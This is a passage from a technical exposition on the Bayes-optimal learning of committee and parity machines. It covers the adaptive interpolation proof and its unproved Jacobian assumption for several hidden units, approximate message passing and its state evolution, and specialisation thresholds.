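The Jacobian condition follows from Liouville's formula, by which a differential equation expands or shrinks small volumes at a rate equal to the divergence of its right-hand side. With $r$ constant and one hidden unit, the divergence is the derivative of $\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle$ with respect to $R_2$. Raising $R_2$ moves part of the hidden inputs from the unknown $U^*$ to the known $V$. A student could ignore this extra information, so it cannot increase the optimal error or reduce the overlap. The divergence is therefore non-negative and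 the determinant is at least one. With several units, the divergence is a sum over matrix entries, and the unproved inequality concerns its sign.

### The upper bound

For the upper bound, $r$ adapts as well. At each time the proof sets

$$r(t)=2\alpha\nabla\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}\big(q(t);\rho\big),\qquad q(t)=\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle_t ,$$

which is a system of differential equations for $R_1$ and $R_2$ together. The divergence gains a term, the derivative of $r$ with respect to $R_1$. For one unit this is $2\alpha\Psi''$ times the derivative of the overlap with respect to $R_1$. The factor $\Psi''$ is non-negative because $\Psi$ is convex, and clearer copies of the weights cannot lower the overlap. Aubin and colleagues prove that the corresponding term is non-negative for any number of units.

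Convexity now does the rest. Since $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are convex, Jensen's inequality moves the time integrals outside the functions, and the expression in the sum rule is at most

$$\int_0^1f_{\rm RS}\big(q(t),r(t)\big)\,dt .$$

The choice of $r(t)$ is the second stationarity equation. By the convexity argument given with those equations, $q(t)$ minimises the potential at this $r(t)$, so

$$f_{\rm RS}\big(q(t),r(t)\big)=\inf_{0\preceq q\preceq\rho}f_{\rm RS}\big(q,r(t)\big)\le\sup_{r\succeq0}\inf_{0\preceq q\preceq\rho}f_{\rm RS}(q,r)$$

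at every time $t$. Integrating over $t$ completes the upper bound, which coincides with the lower one.

### The two paths in the linear example

In the example of linear hidden units with $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=\frac12$, we can follow the paths explicitly. The example violates H1 and H2, but its overlap has a simple equation in the large-$n$ limit. At time $t$, the labels carry the signal with its variance reduced by the factor $1-t$ and have noise of variance $t-R_2+\frac12$, while the copies add a strength $R_1$. The error $e=1-q$ therefore solves

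$$\frac1e=1+R_1+\frac{1-t}{(1-t)\,e+t-R_2+\frac12}.$$

Solving this together with $dR_2/dt=q$ for several constant values of $r$ gives the following numbers.

| Constant $r$ | Overlap averaged over the path | Potential at that overlap | Minimum of the potential over $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.287 | −1.516 | −1.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | −1.516 | −1.574 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −1.516 | −1.516 |
| 2 | 0.600 | −1.516 | −1.622 |

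The potential at the averaged overlap is the same in every row and equals the free entropy $-\frac14-\frac12\ln(4\pi)$ found earlier, as the sum rule requires. The lower bound is weaker for most values of $r$ only because it replaces the actual overlap with the one that minimizes the potential. At $r=1$ the two overlaps coincide, so the bound is exact.

On the path for the upper bound, $r=1$ and $q=\frac12$ at all times. These values satisfy the equation because, with $R_1=t$, $R_2=\frac t2$ and $e=\frac12$, the denominator of the fraction is always $1$ and both sides equal $2$. The adapted path is thus a straight line in this example, and a fixed path would have worked if we had known the optimal overlap in advance.

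The stationarity equations can have several solutions, and a proof cannot assume which of them describes the real model. Barbier and colleagues compare the situation with Talagrand's analysis of a perceptron without a teacher, where the overlaps concentrate only for a limited range of parameters, but the equations have a single solution in that range. With a teacher, the overlaps always concentrate, but there can be many solutions. The differential equation leads the path to the right one by using the model's own overlap.

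### Relaxing the hypotheses

Aubin and colleagues remark that similar approximation arguments to those for one unit extend their theorem in four ways:

- The prior needs only a finite second moment, which admits Gaussian weights.
- The smoothness hypothesis H2 can go, which admits the sign function.
- The data may have any independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero, variance one and a finite third moment.
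- The noise $\Delta$ may be zero when the labels take discrete values.

They do not write these arguments out for several units. Barbier and colleagues give the details in their one-unit paper, for the mutual information instead of the free entropy.

Barbier and colleagues relax the hypothesis on the prior by referring to an argument that Marc Lelarge and Léo Miolane used for matrix estimation, and they omit the details.

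The proof replaces the Gaussian entries of the data matrix, one at a time, with entries from another distribution that has the same mean and variance. This is the Lindeberg method, which is also used to prove the central limit theorem. Because the means and variances match, the first- and second-order effects of each replacement cancel, leaving a third-order effect. An entry influences the hidden inputs only through $X_{\mu i}W_i^*/\sqrt n$, so three derivatives produce a factor $n^{-3/2}$, and the free entropy has a further factor $1/n$. Each replacement therefore changes the free entropy by at most a constant times $n^{-5/2}$. The matrix has $mn\approx\alpha n^2$ entries, so the total change is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The constant depends on the third moments of the data and the prior.

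The result extends to non-smooth activations by approximation. If the activation $\varphi$ has a finite second moment under the Gaussian distribution of the hidden inputs, then for any $\eta > 0$ there is a smooth function $\widehat\varphi$ that vanishes for very large inputs and differs from $\varphi$ by at most $\eta$ in mean square. Barbier and colleagues prove that replacing $\varphi$ with $\widehat\varphi$ changes both the mutual information per dimension and the optimum of the replica-symmetric formula by at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$. The formula is exact for $\widehat\varphi$, so it holds for $\varphi$ up to an error of order $\sqrt\eta$, which can be made arbitrarily small.

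A steep ramp with rounded corners, rising from $-1$ to $1$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, approximates the sign function. For a standard Gaussian input, the mean squared difference between the two is about $0.27\,\delta$. In a committee machine, the approximating networks have smooth units, so the unproved inequality has to hold for them.

The last relaxation lets $\Delta$ tend to zero when the labels are integers. When the noise is small, rounding a noisy label to the nearest integer almost always recovers the clean one (at $\Delta=0.01$, rounding fails about six times in ten million), so removing the noise changes the information in the labels very little. The limit is easier to take in the mutual information, because the free entropy of the noisy model contains the term $-\frac\alpha2\ln(2\pi e\Delta)$, which grows without bound as $\Delta\to0$.

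Aubin and colleagues claim somewhat more in their remark than these arguments prove. Dropping H2 entirely would admit activations whose outputs have infinite variance, but the approximation step requires finite variance. The Lindeberg step uses the prior's third moment, so a finite second moment is not enough either.

The weaker condition on the prior matches the first version of the one-unit theorem, from August 2017. In that version, *Phase Transitions, Optimal Errors and Optimality of Message-Passing in Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) assumes Gaussian data and a prior with a finite second moment, and notes that the activation need not be continuous anywhere. With Gaussian data, the hidden input is exactly Gaussian for fixed weights, so the activation's values on a set of probability zero don't matter.

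With non-Gaussian data, the continuity of the activation can matter. If the weights and inputs are all $\pm1$, every hidden input is a whole number divided by $\sqrt n$. Consider an activation that equals the sign of $x$ when $x$ has the form $k/\sqrt j$ for whole numbers $k$ and $j$, and zero otherwise. With $\pm1$ inputs, each label is the sign of the hidden input, plus noise. With Gaussian inputs, the label is pure noise, because a Gaussian number has zero probability of having that form. The two models share all the moments that appear in the theorem, but only the labels from $\pm1$ inputs contain information about the weights. The final version of the theorem excludes such cases with a continuity condition.

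### The complete theorem for one hidden unit

For $K=1$, the Jacobian condition follows from the argument about ignoring additional knowledge, and the theorem needs no unproved inequality. Barbier and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2019. The model is

$$Y_\mu=\varphi\Big(\tfrac1{\sqrt n}X_\mu W^*,\,A_\mu\Big)+\sqrt\Delta\,Z_\mu ,$$

and the hypotheses, which Barbier and colleagues label h1 to h5, are:

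- h1: The prior has a finite third moment and at least two points in its support.
- h2: For some $\gamma>0$, the average of $|\varphi|^{2+\gamma}$ over the model's hidden inputs stays bounded as $n$ grows.
- h3: The entries of the data matrix are independent, with mean zero, variance one and third moments that stay bounded as $n$ grows.
- h4: For almost every value of the random number $a$, the function $x\mapsto\varphi(x,a)$ is continuous almost everywhere.
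- h5: Either $\Delta>0$, or $\Delta=0$ and $\varphi$ takes values in the natural numbers.

The last condition covers every countable set of labels, because one can number them. Under these hypotheses,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}f_n=\sup_{q\in[0,\rho]}\inf_{r\ge0}f_{\rm RS}(q,r)=\sup_{(q,r)\in\Gamma}f_{\rm RS}(q,r),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of solutions of the stationarity equations. The same pairs $(q,r)$ attain both suprema if the output channel is informative, which means that the probability of at least one label depends on the hidden input. If all moments of the prior are also finite, the absolute value of the overlap between a posterior sample and the truth converges in probability to the optimal $q$, for all but countably many values of $\alpha$. The absolute value is necessary for channels that hide the sign of the weight vector.

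The theorem applies directly to the noiseless perceptron with $\pm1$ weights, where it gives the exponential rate at which the number of weight vectors consistent with every label shrinks as examples are added. For Gaussian weights, the labels do not depend on the length of the weight vector, so the same formula gives the fraction of the sphere still compatible with the data.

The proof uses the Nishimori identity at every stage, and Barbier and colleagues stress that the formula does not hold outside the Bayes-optimal setting.

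Other proofs already existed for the linear channel, $\varphi(x)=x$ with Gaussian noise. Barbier, Mohamad Dia, Macris and Krzakala combined interpolation with an analysis of message passing on spatially coupled systems, which are chains of linked copies of the problem. Galen Reeves and Henry Pfister gave an information-theoretic proof in 2016 by tracking how the mutual information changes as measurements are added one at a time. Barbier and Macris then gave a much shorter proof by adaptive interpolation. The two earlier approaches do not extend easily to non-linear activations or to other kinds of noise.

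## The unproved inequality when there is more than one hidden unit

The proof by adaptive interpolation has one gap when there are two or more hidden units. Aubin and colleagues state the missing step as Assumption 1 in the current arXiv version of their paper and say they have not proved it. Both halves of the theorem need it. Roughly, it requires the average overlap to increase, in a summed sense, when the student knows more about the hidden inputs beforehand. This is easy to prove for one unit, but with several units the overlap is a matrix, and the same argument covers only part of the sum.

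### Why volumes must not shrink

The proof averages over the perturbation $\epsilon$ because the overlap can fail to concentrate at a phase transition. If the differential equation mapped the range of perturbations into a tiny region around such a transition, the overlap would fail to concentrate for almost every $\epsilon$.

Let $v(R)$ be the variance of the overlap at strengths $R=(R_1,R_2)$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian determinant of the map from $\epsilon$ to $R(t,\epsilon)$. Changing variables gives

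$$\int v\big(R(t,\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon=\int \frac{v(R)}{J}\,dR .$$

The concentration argument bounds the integral of $v(R)$ over the strengths. If $J\ge1$, the same bound holds for the average over $\epsilon$. If $J$ were $\frac1{100}$, the bound on that average would be a hundred times weaker.

For $K$ units, $\epsilon$ has $K(K+1)$ independent entries, which makes six for $K=2$ and twelve for $K=3$. At $t=0$ the map is the identity, so $J=1$. Liouville's formula then gives

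$$J(t)=\exp\int_0^t(T_1+T_2)\,ds,$$

$$T_1=\sum_{l\le l'}\frac{\partial(\dot R_1)_{ll'}}{\partial(R_1)_{ll'}},\qquad T_2=\sum_{l\le l'}\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}\langle Q_{ll'}\rangle}{\partial(R_2)_{ll'}},$$

where $\dot R_1$ is the rate at which the path increases $R_1$. The second sum contains the average overlap because the path increases $R_2$ at the rate $\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle$. Each sum has $K(K+1)/2$ terms, including the diagonal ones.

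Assumption 1 is the inequality $T_2\ge0$. On the path for the lower bound, $R_1$ grows at a constant rate, so $T_1=0$ and the assumption gives $J\ge1$. On the path for the upper bound, $\dot R_1=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle)$, and the proof also needs $T_1\ge0$.

In the paper, the lemma before the assumption defines $F^{(1)}$ as the average overlap and $F^{(2)}$ as $2\alpha\nabla\Psi$ evaluated at that overlap, but these two labels are swapped. The differential equation requires the opposite order because $R_2$ follows the overlap, and the lemma's proof and the ranges it gives for the two functions also fit only that order. The inequality the proof uses is therefore the one for $T_2$ above.

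### What more information guarantees

The one-unit argument, that a student can always ignore extra information, extends to matrices. If $R_2$ increases to $R_2+D$, where $D$ has no negative eigenvalue, the optimal error cannot increase in any direction of weight space, so $\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle$ changes by a matrix that also has no negative eigenvalue. With one unit, this is already the inequality $T_2\ge0$.

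For $K=2$, $T_2$ has three terms. Raising only the entry $(R_2)_{11}$ gives the student more information, so $\mathbb{E}\langle Q_{11}\rangle$ cannot fall, and the same holds for the entry $22$. The term that remains is $\partial\mathbb{E}\langle Q_{12}\rangle/\partial(R_2)_{12}$. Raising only the off-diagonal entry changes $R_2$ by a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$. The student learns more about the sum of the two hidden inputs and less about their difference. The argument about ignoring information does not apply to such a trade, so this term could in principle be negative. For general $K$ there are $K$ terms of the safe kind and $K(K-1)/2$ of the doubtful kind.

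### Why the inequality for the noisy copies is provable

The strength $R_1$ of the noisy copies of the weights is also a matrix, yet $T_1\ge0$ holds for any number of units. The reason is that the free entropy $f$ of the interpolating model generates the overlap:

$$\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle=\rho+2\nabla_{R_1}f .$$

The derivative of the overlap with respect to $R_1$ is thus twice the Hessian of $f$ in $R_1$. The mutual information is concave in the signal strength of Gaussian observations, so $f$ is convex in $R_1$ and its Hessian is symmetric and positive semidefinite.

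On the path for the upper bound, the chain rule multiplies this matrix by $2\alpha\nabla^2\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is another convex function, and $T_1$ is the trace of the product. This gives $T_1\ge 0$, because the product $GH$ of two symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues need not be symmetric, but its trace $\mathrm{Tr}(GH)=\mathrm{Tr}(G^{1/2}HG^{1/2})$ is never negative.

For $T_2$, the same identity gives a mixed second derivative of $f$, taken once in $R_1$ and once in $R_2$. Convexity does not determine the sign of mixed derivatives. For example, $x^2+y^2-xy$ is convex, but its mixed derivative is $-1$.

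Swapping the roles of the two variables does not help. If $R_1$ followed the label sensitivity $F$ and $R_2$ grew at a constant rate, the divergence would be the sum of the derivatives of $\mathbb{E}\langle F\rangle$ with respect to $R_1$. Since $\mathbb{E}\langle F\rangle=2\nabla_{R_2}f$, this is the same sum of mixed derivatives, taken in the other order.

Aubin and colleagues note that adaptive interpolation does work with a matrix overlap in low-rank tensor estimation, as Barbier, Clément Luneau and Macris showed in 2019. The path there has a single matrix variable, the strength of noisy copies of the unknown, so the derivatives are of the kind for which the inequality can be proved. The difficulty in the two-layer network comes from combining a matrix overlap with two different path variables.

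### A map that preserves positivity but shrinks volumes

A simple map shows that "more information raises the overlap" is too weak a property for matrices. Rotate a symmetric $2\times2$ matrix by 90 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\b&c\end{pmatrix}\longmapsto\begin{pmatrix}c&-b\\-b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation preserves eigenvalues, so a positive semidefinite matrix stays positive semidefinite. Since the rotation acts linearly on the matrix, increasing the input by a positive semidefinite matrix also increases the output by a positive semidefinite matrix. But the new upper-left entry does not depend on $a$, the new lower-right entry does not depend on $c$, and the off-diagonal entry changes sign. The derivatives of the upper-left, off-diagonal and lower-right entries with respect to their own old values are therefore $0$, $-1$ and $0$.

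If the overlap responded to $R_2$ in this way, the determinant would be $e^{-t}$, or about $0.37$ at $t=1$, so the flow would shrink volumes. The table compares this map with the example of two linear hidden units, at $t=0$, with $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=\frac12$, in the large-$n$ limit and without the perturbation.

| Response of the overlap to $R_2$ | $\partial Q_{11}/\partial R_{11}$ | $\partial Q_{12}/\partial R_{12}$ | $\partial Q_{22}/\partial R_{22}$ | Sum |
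|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear hidden units | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rotation is not a counterexample to Assumption 1, because a network's average overlap is a particular function with more structure than this one property.

### Evidence that the inequality holds

For the linear example we can verify the inequality at every $n$. Let $a=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $X^{\mathsf T}X/n$, and let $\sigma^2=t+2s_n+\Delta-a^{\mathsf T}R_2a$ be the variance of the label when the weights are known. The posterior is Gaussian, and differentiating its covariance gives

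$$T_2=\frac{1-t}{\sigma^4}\;\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\big(a^{\mathsf T}M_i^{-1}a\big)^2,\qquad M_i=I+R_1+\frac{(1-t)\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\,aa^{\mathsf T}.$$

Every term is non-negative. The calculation depends on the linear units, since with sign units the posterior is no longer Gaussian.

For non-linear units, the replica-symmetric formula itself predicts the inequality in the large-$n$ limit. Applied to the interpolating model, the stationarity equations read

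$$q=2\nabla\psi(R_1+r),\qquad r=2\alpha(1-t)\nabla\Psi\big((1-t)q+R_2\big).$$

Let $G=2\nabla^2\psi$ and $H=2\alpha\nabla^2\Psi$ be the matrices of second derivatives at the solution. If $R_2$ changes by a small matrix $\delta R_2$, the overlap changes by

$$\delta q=(1-t)\,GH\,\delta R_2+(1-t)^2\,GH\,\delta q .$$

Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself gives a series in powers of $GH$, which converges when the solution is a non-degenerate maximum of the potential. Both $G$ and $H$ come from convex functions, so $GH$ has no negative eigenvalue, and neither does any of its powers. The sum of the diagonal derivatives is therefore non-negative. The 90-degree rotation has the eigenvalues $1$, $-1$ and $-1$, so it cannot arise in this way.

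This argument makes Assumption 1 plausible but does not prove it, because it presupposes the formula that the theorem is meant to establish. It also describes the limit away from phase transitions, whereas the proof needs the inequality at finite $n$ along the whole path. Near a phase transition the overlap can change abruptly, and its derivatives can grow with $n$.

### The conference version and the current version

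The version that Aubin and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2018 contains no such assumption. They announce a rigorous justification of the physicists' methods in the abstract, and they list only the hypotheses H1, H2 and H3 in the theorem. In the proof of the lower bound, they write of $T_2$ that "this sum of partials is always positive", and refer to the long version on arXiv for the details. They do the same for $T_1+T_2$ in the proof of the upper bound.

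The current arXiv version keeps and proves the claim for $T_1$, but turns the claim for $T_2$ into Assumption 1. It cites work from April 2019, so it was revised after the conference. The formula did not change between the versions. Aubin's doctoral thesis, defended in December 2020, still states the theorem under Assumption 1.

Readers who know only the conference paper will take the theorem to be unconditional. A later paper, *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (2024), credits Aubin and colleagues with proving the formula for the committee machine, and adds that the proof applies with the obvious changes to any multi-index model. In such a model the label depends on the input only through a few linear projections, as in the weight-learning model. The method does extend this way, but the extended proof still needs Assumption 1. That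 assumption involves the output channel, so verifying it for one network does not verify it for another.

### Ways round the assumption

A limited search found no later proof that removes Assumption 1, though one may exist. The closest candidate is a theorem in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025), which gives the Bayes-optimal error when each example is a sequence of vectors rather than a single vector. The theorem's condition concerns the optimum of a sup-inf problem over the overlap matrix, while Assumption 1 concerns the path used in the proof, so the theorem's statement does not settle whether the assumption is still necessary.

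A weaker inequality, $T_2 \ge -C$ with a constant $C$ independent of $n$, would be enough. The determinant would then be at least $e^{-C}$, so the bound on the variance of the overlap would grow by a factor of at most $e^C$ and would still vanish as $n$ grows. Even the response in the rotation example would therefore not break the argument. The argument could fail if $T_2$ decreased without bound as $n$ increased. The hypotheses H1 to H3 do not obviously exclude this, because the derivatives of the overlap contain posterior correlations multiplied by $n$.

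Symmetry offers another route for networks with interchangeable units, such as the committee machine with independent, identically distributed weights. One could restrict $\epsilon$ and the path to matrices whose diagonal entries are all equal and whose off-diagonal entries are all equal. The average overlap then has the same form. Such a matrix has only two distinct eigenvalues, one for the sum of the units and one for the differences between them, and its eigenvectors never change. More information cannot lower either eigenvalue of the overlap. In these coordinates both terms of the divergence are therefore non-negative, and the inequality needs no assumption. (The 90-degree rotation merely swaps the two eigenvalues, so its diagonal derivatives now sum to zero.)

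With this restriction, the concentration bound no longer applies as it stands, because it averages over all symmetric perturbations, not only this small family. A model could have two equally good solutions that favour different units, with unequal diagonal entries in the overlap matrix. A perturbation that treats all units alike could not select one of them, and the overlap would not concentrate. For $K=2$, Aubin and colleagues searched numerically and found no such solutions, but a proof would have to exclude them.

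Another approach does not need a path that follows the overlap, so no Jacobian condition arises. For the estimation of finite-rank matrices, Jean-Christophe Mourrat treated the free entropy as a function of time and of a matrix of signal strengths, and showed that its limit is the solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation from mechanics. In the weight-learning model, the non-linear term of this equation would be the trace of the product of the gradients in $R_1$ and $R_2$. Such a product is neither convex nor concave, which makes it harder to show that the limit is the right solution.

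## What the formula predicts about learning

Solving the stationarity equations at each sample ratio gives the smallest error any student can reach. For networks with non-linear hidden units, the learning curves show a transition that physicists call specialisation. Below a critical sample ratio, the student's estimates of the teacher's weight vectors all coincide, so its hidden units all compute the same function. Above that ratio, each hidden unit matches a different unit of the teacher.

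When the units are interchangeable, all entries of the overlap matrix $q$ are equal in the unspecialised state, whereas the diagonal entries differ from the off-diagonal ones in the specialised state. An unspecialised student has learned something about the sum of the teacher's weight vectors but nothing about their differences. This uses the data well when there are few examples, because a committee's majority vote mostly follows the sum, and one vector takes fewer examples to learn than $K$ vectors.

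Both states can satisfy the stationarity equations at the same sample ratio. The state with the larger potential gives the optimal error, but a practical algorithm may find the other.

### Approximate message passing

Aubin and colleagues adapted approximate message passing (AMP) to networks with several hidden units. AMP is a simplified form of belief propagation, an algorithm in which the variables of a problem exchange estimates of one another until they agree. For each input coordinate $i$, it stores an estimate $\hat w_i$ of the $K$ weights and a $K\times K$ covariance $\hat C_i$ that describes the remaining uncertainty. Each iteration has four steps:

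1. Predict the hidden inputs of every example, with covariance $V_\mu=\frac1n\sum_iX_{\mu i}^2\hat C_i$ and mean
$$\omega_\mu=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_iX_{\mu i}\hat w_i-V_\mu\,g_\mu^{\rm old}.$$
2. Compare the prediction with the label by computing $g_\mu=\nabla_\omega\ln p(Y_\mu\mid\omega_\mu)$, the same sensitivity that appears in the label problem.
3. For each coordinate, add up the evidence from all examples. The result behaves like a noisy copy of that row of weights.
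4. Update $\hat w_i$ and $\hat C_i$ to the posterior mean and covariance in the weight problem, given that noisy copy.

The term $V_\mu g_\mu^{\rm old}$ in the first step is the Onsager correction. The label of example $\mu$ already influenced the estimates $\hat w_i$ in the previous iteration, and without the correction AMP would count that evidence again.

Each iteration of the algorithm mainly multiplies by the data matrix and its transpose, so it is fast for small $K$. For $K>2$, the integrals over the hidden inputs slow the algorithm down.

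### State evolution and the computational gap

As $n$ grows, a short recursion predicts the overlap $q^t$ between AMP's estimate after $t$ iterations and the teacher's weights:

$$r^t=2\alpha\nabla\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}(q^t;\rho),\qquad q^{t+1}=2\nabla\psi_{P_0}(r^t).$$

This recursion is called state evolution. The first equation gives the signal strength of the noisy copies in step 3, and the second gives the overlap that a student achieves from copies of that strength. At a fixed point, $q^{t+1}=q^t$ and the two equations become the stationarity equations of the replica-symmetric potential, so the fixed points of AMP are exactly the critical points of that potential.

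We can also show that AMP never moves downhill. After optimising over $r$, the potential is $F(q)=\alpha\Psi(q)-\psi^*(q)$, where $\psi^*(q)=\sup_r[\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq)-\psi(r)]$. The function $\Psi$ is convex, so it lies above its tangent at $q^t$:

$$F(q)\ \ge\ \alpha\Psi(q^t)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big[r^t(q-q^t)\big]-\psi^*(q).$$

The two sides are equal at $q=q^t$, and the right-hand side is largest at $q=2\nabla\psi(r^t)$, which is $q^{t+1}$, so $F(q^{t+1})\ge F(q^t)$. Starting from almost no information, AMP climbs the potential until it reaches a critical point, which need not be the highest one.

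At a continuous transition, the maximum that AMP follows changes smoothly, and AMP remains optimal. At a first-order transition, a second maximum appears away from the first and eventually becomes higher. The optimal overlap then jumps to the new maximum, while AMP stays at the old one until it is no longer a maximum. In this range of sample ratios, called the computational gap, the examples contain enough information for a low error, but AMP does not reach it.

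Gerbelot and Berthier (2021), in *Graph-based Approximate Message Passing Iterations*, prove state evolution for a broad family of AMP algorithms. Their theorem assumes Gaussian data matrices and sufficiently regular update functions, and it covers any fixed number of iterations as the dimensions grow. They extend it to estimates with several columns and to data from a hidden teacher, both of which the committee machine requires. This result does not depend on Assumption 1, so when $K>1$ we know what AMP achieves with more certainty than we know the optimum.

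Whether the gap applies to other algorithms depends on the algorithm. Michael Celentano, Andrea Montanari and Yuchen Wu proved that AMP is optimal among first-order methods, which repeatedly multiply by the data matrix and apply simple functions to the result. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* builds on this result, and the algorithms it covers include neural networks trained with gradient descent. AMP is conjectured to be the best of all polynomial-time algorithms for these models. In support, Aubin and colleagues note that gradient-based methods, spectral methods and semidefinite programming did not achieve a lower error than AMP in the Bayes-optimal models studied earlier.

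### Two hidden units

The votes of two sign units can tie, in which case Aubin and colleagues set the label to $0$. They also analysed the parity machine with two units. The table gives the critical values of $\alpha=m/n$ for both machines.

| Network with $K=2$ | Weights | AMP specialises | AMP learns perfectly | Perfect learning is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Gaussian | 2.04 | – | – |
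| Committee | ±1 | 1.58 | 1.99 | 1.54 |
| Parity | Gaussian | 2.48 | – | – |
| Parity | ±1 | 2.49 | 3.03 | 2.00 |

For Gaussian weights the committee's transition is continuous. The two weight estimates begin to separate at a sample ratio of 2.04, and the error then falls quickly. The error stays above zero at any finite ratio, because a finite number of labels per dimension cannot determine real-valued weights exactly.

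For ±1 weights, AMP specialises continuously at 1.58 and jumps to zero error at 1.99. The specialised maximum with perfect overlap is already the highest at 1.54, so between 1.54 and 1.99 a student with unlimited computing time could identify all the weights, but AMP cannot.

The last column agrees with the earlier bound of at least $Kn$ examples for ±1 weights and labels. For the parity machine the bound is $\alpha\ge2$, and the predicted threshold of 2.00 equals it. A committee label can also be $0$, with probability $\frac12$, so it carries up to 1.5 bits instead of one. This lowers the bound to $\alpha\ge\frac43$, somewhat below the predicted threshold of 1.54.

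We can also check the parity machine's specialisation threshold by hand. Its labels do not change when we flip the signs of both weight vectors, so $q=0$ is always a fixed point, and specialisation begins when this point becomes unstable. Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, give the critical ratio for such cases when $\rho=I$:

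$$\frac1{\alpha_c}=\sup_{M\succeq0,\ \|M\|_F=1}\Big\|\mathbb{E}_y\big[(C_y-I)\,M\,(C_y-I)\big]\Big\|_F ,$$

where $C_y$ is the covariance of the hidden inputs given the label $y$. The formula comes from expanding state evolution around $q=0$, where the expectation is the factor by which one iteration multiplies a small overlap, divided by $\alpha$. For the parity machine, a label says nothing about either hidden input alone, but their product has the conditional mean $2y/\pi$. The matrix $C_y-I$ therefore has zeros on the diagonal and $2y/\pi$ off it, which gives

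$$\alpha_c=\frac{\pi^2}4\approx2.47 .$$

This value depends on the prior only through its covariance, so it applies to both Gaussian and ±1 weights. The differences between 2.47, 2.48 and 2.49 probably come from numerical error.

AMP cannot leave a fixed point at $q=0$ if it starts exactly there, and the formula assumes a tiny initial hint about the weights. Defilippis and colleagues use a spectral method that needs no hint. They linearise AMP around $q=0$, which turns it into repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix, and show that the leading eigenvector of that matrix correlates with the teacher's weights above the same $\alpha_c$.

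To test state evolution, Aubin and colleagues ran AMP from random initial estimates on networks with $n=10{,}000$, averaging over 10 random instances per point. AMP converged in every trial for the committee machine. The measured errors and overlaps agreed closely with the predicted curves. This supports state evolution but does not test the information-theoretic thresholds of 1.54 and 2.00, because AMP does not reach the corresponding solutions.

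The thresholds come from solving the equations numerically. Under Assumption 1, the theorem guarantees that the highest critical point gives the free entropy, but it does not locate that point.

### Many hidden units

As $K$ grows, the integrals require too much computation, but the potential simplifies. Aubin and colleagues use Gaussian weights and let $K$ go to infinity after $n$, so that the hidden layer remains tiny compared with the input. Specialisation then requires a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, so the natural variable is $\tilde\alpha=\alpha/K$.

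At this scale the student learns the sum of the weight vectors almost exactly, since it is only one direction out of $K$. What remains is the overlap $q_d$ between matching units beyond what the sum explains. To leading order, the potential per hidden unit, measured from the unspecialised state, is

$$\Phi(q_d)=\tfrac12\big[q_d+\ln(1-q_d)\big]+\tilde\alpha\big[\Psi_1(\gamma)-\Psi_1(\tfrac2\pi)\big],\qquad \gamma=\tfrac2\pi\big(1-q_d+\arcsin q_d\big),$$

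where $\Psi_1$ is the label free entropy of a single sign unit. As before, the first term is the loss from aligning the weights and the second is the gain from better predictions. Evaluating $\Phi$ numerically shows how the transition develops:

| $\tilde\alpha$ | $q_d=0$ | $0.5$ | $0.8$ | $0.9$ | $0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | −0.036 | −0.057 | −0.067 | −0.092 |
| 7.4 | 0 | −0.032 | −0.038 | −0.030 | −0.039 |
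| 8 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.008 | +0.024 | +0.041 |

At $\tilde\alpha=7$ the potential decreases monotonically with $q_d$. At $\tilde\alpha=7.4$ it has a second maximum near $q_d=0.9$, lower than the one at zero, and at $\tilde\alpha=8$ the second maximum is higher. Aubin and colleagues find that the specialised solution appears at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.17$ and becomes optimal at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.65$.

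Before the transition, the error stays on a plateau where $q_d=0$, $\gamma=\frac2\pi$, and half the mean-square error is $\frac1\pi\arccos\frac2\pi\approx0.28$. A student who always guesses the more probable label is wrong about 21% of the time there. When $\tilde\alpha$ reaches 7.65, $q_d$ jumps to about 0.94, which lowers the error from 0.28 to about 0.20. For large $\tilde\alpha$, the error decreases as $1.25/\tilde\alpha$.

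AMP does not make this jump, because the unspecialised solution remains a local maximum of the potential. For small $q_d$, specialisation lowers the potential by $\frac14q_d^2$ and raises it only by a term of order $q_d^3$, since $\arcsin q_d-q_d\approx\frac16q_d^3$. However large $\tilde\alpha$ is, a small enough step towards specialisation therefore lowers the potential, so AMP stays on the plateau at 0.28.

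The formula for $\Phi$ omits corrections to the label term that are smaller by a factor $1/K$, and these could contain a gain proportional to $q_d^2$. Summed over all examples, such a gain would be of order $\alpha q_d^2/K$, which becomes comparable to the total loss of $\frac14Kq_d^2$ when $\alpha$ is of order $K^2$. Aubin and colleagues conclude that AMP stays unspecialised as long as $\alpha$ is much smaller than $K^2$. They did not calculate the correction, so it is unknown whether AMP specialises at that scale. With 100 hidden units, the optimal estimator would need about 765 examples per input dimension to specialise, while AMP would need at least on the order of 10,000, up to an unknown constant factor.

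These results have less support than those for two hidden units. The expansion in $K$ uses methods from theoretical physics and comes without error bounds. It also assumes that $q$ stays the same when the hidden units are permuted.

### Why ReLU units specialise gradually

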